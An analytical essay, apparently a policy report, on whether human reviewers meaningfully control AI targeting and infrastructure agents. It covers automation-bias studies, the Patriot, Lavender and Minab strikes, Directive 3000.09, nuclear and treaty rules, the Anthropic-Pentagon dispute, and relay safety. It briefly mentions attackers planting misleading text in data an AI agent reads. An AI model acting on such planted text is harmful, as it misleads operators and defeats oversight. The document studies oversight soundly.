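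Language models may be harder to review than these systems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the models explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible. An officer who reads that a building is a weapons store "because vehicles arrive only at night" has a reason to agree, and may stop looking for other explanations, such as that the building is a bakery.

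A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests that reviewers still miss a system's errors after a short course in using AI. All 44 doctors had received 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases with access to a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure how much good advice helps.

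### When people trust too much or too little

The usual explanation for automation bias is limited attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, they found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. This would apply to an officer who is also answering a radio and watching two other screens.

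Reviewers over-trust a system more when it performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking a system that is nearly always right usually turns up no errors, so it seems like wasted effort.

People can also miss events that a system fails to report. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments. Some had an automated aid that was usually reliable but failed to report six events. These students noticed 59% of those events, while students with no aid noticed 97%. The aircraft studies could not measure such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a suggestion. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be staff overlooking a hospital that the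 agent fails to mention.

Under-trust is more common among people who know very little about AI, are confident in their own ability, or have recently seen the system fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that a single failure can make people distrust a system that is normally very reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed a fighter was descending to attack them. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. It also shows that stress can make people trust a machine too little as well as too much.

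### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a day. The number of bad ones that a reviewer approves is

*wrong approvals* = *recommendations* × *error rate* × (1 − *catch rate*)

where the catch rate is the share of errors the reviewer notices. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30 wrong recommendations pass each day. A more accurate agent should reduce this number, but less than one might expect if its accuracy also makes the reviewer less alert.

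| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Wrong recommendations a day | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 2% | 40% | 20 | 12 |
| 2% | 10% | 20 | 18 |

These rates are illustrations, but experiments show that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in images resembling luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

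At 20 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take about five and a half hours, which one officer could do in a shift. At ten minutes each, they take about 167 hours and need twenty-one officers working eight-hour shifts. If 50 of the 1,000 cases contain errors and the longer review raises the catch rate from 40% to 80%, it would prevent 20 wrong approvals a day for about 161 extra hours of work, or eight hours per error prevented. The extra time is easily justified if an error could kill a family, but not if the agent only schedules supply trucks, because a misdirected truck can turn round.

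A second reviewer might help too. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of errors, both will miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them, and 18 wrong recommendations will pass instead of 30. But if both read the same misleading summary, they may well miss the same errors. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested pairs of people in a simulated cockpit. The pairs followed wrong automated instructions, and overlooked events the automation had missed, as often as people working alone.

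Reviewers also refuse correct recommendations. If the reviewer in the first example wrongly refused 5% of the 950 correct ones, there would be about 48 mistaken refusals and 20 justified ones. A commander who looked only at the refusals would find that about seven in ten were wrong, and might tell the reviewer to trust the agent more, even though the reviewer was preventing 20 mistaken strikes a day.

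### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot killed both crew members of a British Tornado, which the system had misclassified as a missile aimed at radar sites. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Patriot software was much simpler than an AI agent, but its operators, like people reviewing an agent's decisions, had to judge a machine's classification quickly.

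The British Ministry of Defence reported that the Tornado's identification signal was not working and that the battery lacked the communications to give its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats and much less to identify false alarms. The US Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation's normal practice favoured the automatic settings.

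Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. A more sceptical crew might have hesitated, but it would have had little independent information and perhaps only seconds to live if the threat had been real. A working identification signal and a link to other radars would have had the best chance of preventing the deaths.

### The Lavender list

The evidence about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male. If the first two figures were right, about 3,700 people were listed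 wrongly, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

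The public record doesn't show how long officers spent on each target or how many they refused, so it can't settle the dispute. The two accounts imply different remedies, though. If officers were approving names in 20 seconds, more time and staff might have saved lives. If commanders had knowingly accepted a 10% error rate, a stricter standard would have helped more, because even a diligent officer applying the commanders' standard would have approved many of the system's errors.

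### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles. When the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, the American government had not directly accepted blame or released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school.

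Many people suspected from the start that AI was to blame for the school strike in Minab, partly because the military was relying on the Maven Smart System in the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). But the military's use of Maven doesn't show what happened in Minab. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that humans were at fault. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there had been "some confusion" at first about why the school was on the target list.

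The reports most consistently point to old data. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that military investigators were likely to blame outdated targeting information. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarises the same newspaper's reporting, an intelligence database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that someone also missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that military computer systems did not exchange information.

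Bloomberg's October reporting gave AI a larger role. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had included the mislabelled site in its first-day recommendations, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

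These reports are compatible. According to all of them, the original error was in human-maintained records, and according to Bloomberg, the software passed it on and the reviewers failed to catch it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, so the claim about excessive confidence in Maven still rests on unnamed sources.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. A planner with a paper map and the same database could have chosen the same building. However, Maven reportedly cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and in those hours somebody might have looked at a recent photograph. The UN mission described the school as "clearly identifiable", according to Crust News. If that is right, a reviewer with a current image and a few minutes would have had a good chance of stopping the strike. A reviewer who checked Maven's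 proposal against the outdated database would have found no discrepancy.

The mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). A criminal court would require stronger proof, and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible. According to Crust News, the mission thought the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. That would matter in court, because an honest mistake about a target, even a careless one, is usually a defence.

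Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second program could help if it compares the database with new satellite images. If it only checks the database for consistency, it won't catch the error when every entry describes a school as a barracks.

### What an approval proves

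On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Oliverio reports that she questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

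Her testimony included no measured error rates. The experiments support her central point, since participants who were free to reject wrong advice still followed some of it. They also suggest that an army could get better evidence of control by recording how often its officers refuse a recommendation, how often those refusals turn out to be right, and how many known errors they catch in a test. A refusal rate alone would prove little, because an officer who refuses one proposal in a hundred may be careless or may be working with an excellent agent.

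### Measured remedies

In a 2000 cockpit study, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A warning to check the machine's advice is of little use when the machine gives none. An officer would also need a routine for finding what the agent has left out, such as checking a separate list of schools and hospitals before every strike.

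Reviewers can be more careful when they feel accountable for their work. In another experiment published in 2000, the same researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. In a 1998 study of professional pilots led by Mosier, telling them that they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already expect to answer for their mistakes, so a reminder adds little. The evidence suggests that an army should want its reviewers to feel accountable, but should not expect a formal warning to make them feel that way.

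Requiring people to reach their own judgement first reduces their reliance on the AI. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Requiring a provisional answer therefore suits decisions where following bad advice does more damage than ignoring good advice, which includes most air strikes but not all decisions made in infrastructure control rooms.

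Planting errors addresses the problem that real ones are rare. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see weapons more often and supervisors can measure how many they miss. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. An army could likewise mix ten recommendations it knows are wrong into each day's thousand. If an officer caught 40 of the 100 planted over ten days, the true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what those are. A separate safeguard would also have to stop any planted recommendation that an officer approved from reaching a weapon.

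Giving reviewers more time does not help much by itself. In the tumour-cell experiment, the frequency of automation bias was about 7% with or without time pressure. Extra time is most useful when the reviewer can use it to get new evidence, such as another photograph.

### When people and machines do better together

A person and a machine together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose the agent misses 10% of protected buildings and an officer misses 20%. If their errors are independent and either can veto a strike, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. But together they will also veto more lawful strikes by mistake than either would alone.

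Christian Leibig and colleagues found an advantage of this kind in a 2022 study of breast cancer screening, using past mammograms from Germany. Their AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. They then simulated having the AI decide only the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to a radiologist. Together, they detected a share of cancers 2.6 percentage points higher than radiologists alone did, with fewer false alarms. The AI decided about 63% of the cases, which would give radiologists more time for the difficult ones.

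A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent will often overrule it wrongly, unless the reviewer has information that the agent lacks.

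Leibig's arrangement also depends on the machine having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Using the old database would not in itself have lowered a targeting system's confidence about the school in Minab, so the system would not have referred the school to a person for a closer look. To catch errors of that kind, an army would have to choose cases for careful review by how much harm a mistake could do, regardless of the machine's confidence.

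## What human control do military rules require?

Armies largely decide for themselves how carefully their officers review a strike, because the rules on human control are looser than many public statements suggest. Some rules do not require anyone to approve individual attacks. A useful test of a rule is whether it specifies who must make the decision, and whether anyone outside the armed forces can check that this person made it. If the rule doesn't specify who decides, investigators looking into a mistaken strike have to work out who was supposed to. The public has to rely on the army's own account of whether its officers followed the rule if nobody outside can check.

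### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but deliberately doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may need less human input than an armed drone circling over a city.

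An officer can exercise judgement over the use of force without approving each attack, by deciding where to launch a weapon and how long to let it search. Under the directive, the weapon may then choose its own targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get such a weapon approved. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Pentagon's policy. The revised directive doesn't contain it either.

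The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and this determines whether senior officials must review them.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a missile fired at a building an officer has chosen | Selects each target or specific group of targets | No |
| Supervised defensive weapon, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Can stop the weapon | No, if it attacks only equipment and defends certain bases, ships or vehicles |
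| Most other autonomous weapons, such as a drone that searches a district for weapons stores | Need not do anything after activating it | Yes, before development and again before use |

Keeping a human in the loop is therefore one way to avoid the senior review, not a general requirement. At each review, three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, they must verify that realistic tests and a legal review support its use. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. A version with substantially different software or targets needs a new review. The deputy secretary can waive all these requirements for urgent military need.

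An inquiry could easily identify these officials, but they approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before it kills anyone. The directive requires people who order or operate weapons to take appropriate care and obey the laws of war, though it does not require any particular person to decide on each attack.

Even the semi-autonomous category leaves some doubt about who chose the target. A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific group that an operator can select, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

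The directive has a larger gap for AI agents that propose targets. It does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so a planning tool such as Agent Network may fall outside it. If such a tool is part of a weapon system, the combined system can still count as semi-autonomous, because that category allows software to find possible targets and point them out as long as an operator makes the selection. The system would then need testing but not review by the three officials. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents belong in the Pentagon's categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system, which would be sensible because human reviewers often miss a system's errors.

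Outsiders learn little about how the directive works in practice. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

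Congress can see more because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons it approves. Legislators can learn from these notices and reports which weapons exist, but not whether an officer exercised judgement before a particular strike.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official overstated how strict the directive is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". This may fairly describe current practice, since Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the military can change that practice without changing the directive.

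The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would protect American troops from friendly fire. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the latest public version appears to be the one from January 2023. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public may never see all of the new policy.

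### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons have the strictest rules. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear strike, and officers must authenticate the order before carrying it out. The defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take deliberate action to carry out the president's decision. The Pentagon was more explicit in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing such a decision. This shows that the Pentagon does use the phrase when it means to require a human in the loop.

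The provision in the 2025 act is a statement of policy, with no penalty or inspection. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would go further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so a human would have to decide on the launch, but an AI system could help choose the targets. It could also summarise the warning of an attack for a president who might have only ten minutes to respond.

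Other governments have made similar promises. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such commitment China had made jointly with the United States. It covers less than the 2022 promise because it applies only to the decision, not to the information behind it.

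The other five nuclear-armed states took part in neither statement. Russia's doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, but the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker would have the authority to launch. India reserves the decision for civilian political leaders, while Pakistan gives it to a National Command Authority headed by the prime minister. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. A North Korean law of 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Outsiders cannot tell whether a computer would launch that strike or officers would do so under standing orders.

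These rules are unusually clear about who must decide, but governments cannot inspect each other's launch procedures. Self-interest partly makes up for this. A leader who let software start a nuclear war by mistake would probably be a target of the retaliation, so most leaders have good reason to keep the decision for themselves. But a leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack has reason to make sure that retaliation happens without them. Perimeter was a response to that fear, though its designers still left the last step to people.

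### What Trump and Xi agreed

The latest understanding between the United States and China may cover all military uses of AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

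Bessent first said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which requires much less human control. The American campaign against Iran, for example, was a major operation that included thousands of strikes. Under the second description, software could have chosen every target once the president had ordered the campaign.

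"Involved" is also a weak word, because it doesn't specify who must take part or what they must do. A technician who switches on a targeting system is involved in what it does, and so is an officer who approves sixty proposals without reading them.

The AsiaOne report contains no agreed text and no Chinese account of the meeting. It mentions safeguards besides human involvement, but does not describe them or any means of verification. If the governments have nothing more precise in writing, each can interpret the understanding as it likes, and neither could easily show that the other had broken it.

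Verification would be difficult even with a treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the same drone may be able to attack with or without human approval. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. An inspector who took the drone apart would not learn how an army planned to use it. Records of past attacks would be better evidence, but neither country is likely to show them to the other.

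The understanding could still lead to something more useful, such as a narrower written agreement. For example, the two governments would find it easier to define human control over attacks on each other's early-warning satellites than over every military decision.

### The Geneva talks

The widest negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The legal news site Jurist reports that the members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

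Most governments had wanted stronger rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations on a binding instrument or were open to them. At an earlier meeting in March, more than 70 states had backed a binding standard of human control over a weapon throughout its life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

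The United States has made three main arguments against such a standard. It says the laws of war already require human judgement where it matters most, such as when a commander distinguishes soldiers from civilians or decides whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It also argues that fixed rules would put law-abiding armies at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever weapon they use. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. At the November conference it favoured voluntary norms.

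Russia likewise argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. It also raised procedural objections, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how these affected the final text. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions but whose legal force was left open. Russia reportedly objected to all of these terms. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

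Løvold, who wants binding rules, concludes that Russia and the United States have kept a veto and that other states should pursue a treaty elsewhere. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Both views have some merit. The experts have gained a mandate to write an instrument, but the governments that weakened the mandate can block whatever the experts produce.

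The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area and length of an attack, and require human supervision. An army could comply with much of this without anyone approving each strike. But the limits would be easier to check than a general duty to exercise judgement, because a strike outside the permitted area leaves physical evidence and an officer's state of mind does not.

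The American argument about existing law is partly right. That law binds the people who use a weapon, however the weapon works, and an officer who launches one without regard for civilians already breaks it. The argument about accountability is weaker, because a court often cannot convict anyone for an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one. The Lieber Institute article, which is broadly sympathetic to American flexibility, warns that the standard could become a formality without safeguards such as minimum review procedures.

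A treaty requiring meaningful human control would settle little unless it also stated who must decide and what records they must keep. States could negotiate such a treaty outside the convention, as they did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, though their use or supply of the banned weapons became harder to defend in public.

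### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how armies use AI. Anthropic's arrangements with the Pentagon included safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the two safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

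Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. A company that knows how its product fails has good reason to refuse to supply it for a use it considers dangerous. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already governed autonomous weapons, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. It is also concerned that soldiers who depend on a model could be in danger if its supplier disabled it during a battle.

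Each side has a point, but neither position provides much human control. The Pentagon relies on a directive that does not require a human to approve each attack. Anthropic's safeguard would have ruled out one kind of use, but would not have required a named officer to decide on a strike. The company might also have had trouble detecting a violation of the safeguard, because suppliers usually see little of what happens on classified networks.

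The safeguard allowed software that suggests targets to people. A paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that the Pentagon used Claude within the Maven Smart System during the Iran campaign, while the dispute was going on. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented a mistake like the one in Minab, where people reportedly approved a target that the software had recommended.

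Government policy has since moved to the Pentagon's side. Trump's June memorandum orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets this as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Even if Anthropic wins in court, an agency that follows the memorandum will have little reason to accept such limits in a new contract.

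OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon after the dispute began. According to the Lieber Institute article, the agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a limit is only as strict as the policy it refers to, and Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to approve weapons that attack without a human in the loop.

### A minimum set by Congress

Congress could impose requirements that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could change alone. The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. It would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense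 bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

These phrases are not much clearer than the directive's. NOTUS points out that the bill does not describe what human judgement would look like. The bill's technical requirements are more promising. Liang says operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

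These records would help with the second part of the test. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could see what information the system had about the building and how it produced its proposal. But the records would be less useful if nobody independent examined them. The draft gives an important role in testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

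The bill may not become law in this form. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. Leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had published separate versions that day.

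ARI proposes a rule that is easier to measure, in which Congress would guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences against fast attacks, such as incoming missiles. Suppliers would also have to document a system's training data and known failures before the Pentagon could award a contract.

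An inspector could check compliance with a five-second rule from a log. The rule could also prevent the worst cases, in which a weapon fires before its supervisor has understood the warning on the screen. But five seconds is only long enough to stop an obvious mistake. At the pace of the Iran campaign, an officer could give each of a day's 340 targets five seconds and finish in 28 minutes. Armies might also treat the legal minimum as the normal time for a review.

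Congress could get closer to passing both parts of the test by requiring a named officer to approve each planned strike on a building, and requiring the software to record which evidence that officer opened and for how long. The Pentagon's inspector general and cleared congressional staff could then examine a random sample, including strikes that nobody had complained about, without publishing any secrets. If a record showed that an officer spent eight seconds reviewing a strike on a school and never opened a photograph, it would be hard to argue that the officer had exercised appropriate human judgement.

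## When can infrastructure be left to automatic control?

Power companies have left some urgent decisions to machines for more than a century. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, protective relays can disconnect the line in less than 0.1 seconds, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Chemical plants have shutdown systems that close valves when a tank gets too hot. No person approves these actions, and the devices have no stake in the outcome, so a rule that every grave decision needs a decision-maker with a personal stake would prohibit them.

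### Why engineers trust relays and shutdown systems

Each of these devices has one narrow function. A shutdown system consists of sensors, a simple logic unit and a valve. It works separately from the plant's ordinary controls, so a fault in those controls should not disable it.

Engineers can also estimate how often a shutdown system will fail. For a system with a single valve, the usual approximation is

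*chance of failure when needed* = *failure rate* × *time between tests* ÷ 2

If the valve sticks unnoticed once in 100 years on average and the staff test it every year, the chance that it won't work in an emergency is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If the tank overheats once in ten years, the system will fail to stop an accident about once in 2,000 years. The international standard IEC 61511 sorts shutdown systems into levels by their chance of failing in an emergency. This system is level 2, which covers chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A plant that needs a lower chance of failure can test the valve more often or add a second one.

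A known failure rate does not have to be very low. In recent years, roughly 7% of relay operations on the North American grid have been wrong, and most of these errors disconnected a healthy line. Power companies tolerate this because they run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line. For a relay, a disconnected line is the safe state, the condition to return to whenever something is wrong. For the tank, the safe state is usually a closed feed valve and full cooling. Many feed valves have a spring that closes them if the shutdown system loses power.

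| Reason for trust | Relay or shutdown system | AI agent in control of a grid or plant |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow function | Compares a few measurements with fixed settings | Pursues a broad goal with many tools |
| Known failure rate | Comes from service records and regular tests | Unknown for unusual situations, and may change with each new model |
| Safe state | Line disconnected, or feed valve closed | Engineers must define one for everything the agent controls |
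| Certification | Assessors apply long-established standards | Standards for AI in industrial control are immature |
| Named owner | The company that runs it | The same company |

An agent, like a relay, can have a named owner, and engineers can often define a safe state for the equipment it controls, but its failure rate is much harder to establish. If an agent handled 3,000 simulated emergencies without an error, an engineer could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, because an agent that failed once in 1,000 times would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this assumes that real emergencies resemble the simulated ones. A valve is about equally likely to stick in any emergency, whereas an agent's errors may be concentrated in situations that nobody thought to simulate. An attacker could also plant misleading text in the data the agent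 reads. And when the developer replaces the model, engineers have to repeat the tests.

### A short circuit and an overload

The most common type of relay on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current to get the line's apparent impedance, measured in ohms. A healthy line carrying 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts, for example, has an apparent impedance of 200 ohms. If a branch touches the line, the voltage at the relay might fall to 100,000 volts and the current rise to 10,000 amperes, which reduces the impedance to 10 ohms. This is well below the relay's setting, so the relay opens a circuit breaker.

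The relay has three such settings, called zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly beyond the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches much further and acts after a longer delay, as a backup in case a relay elsewhere fails.

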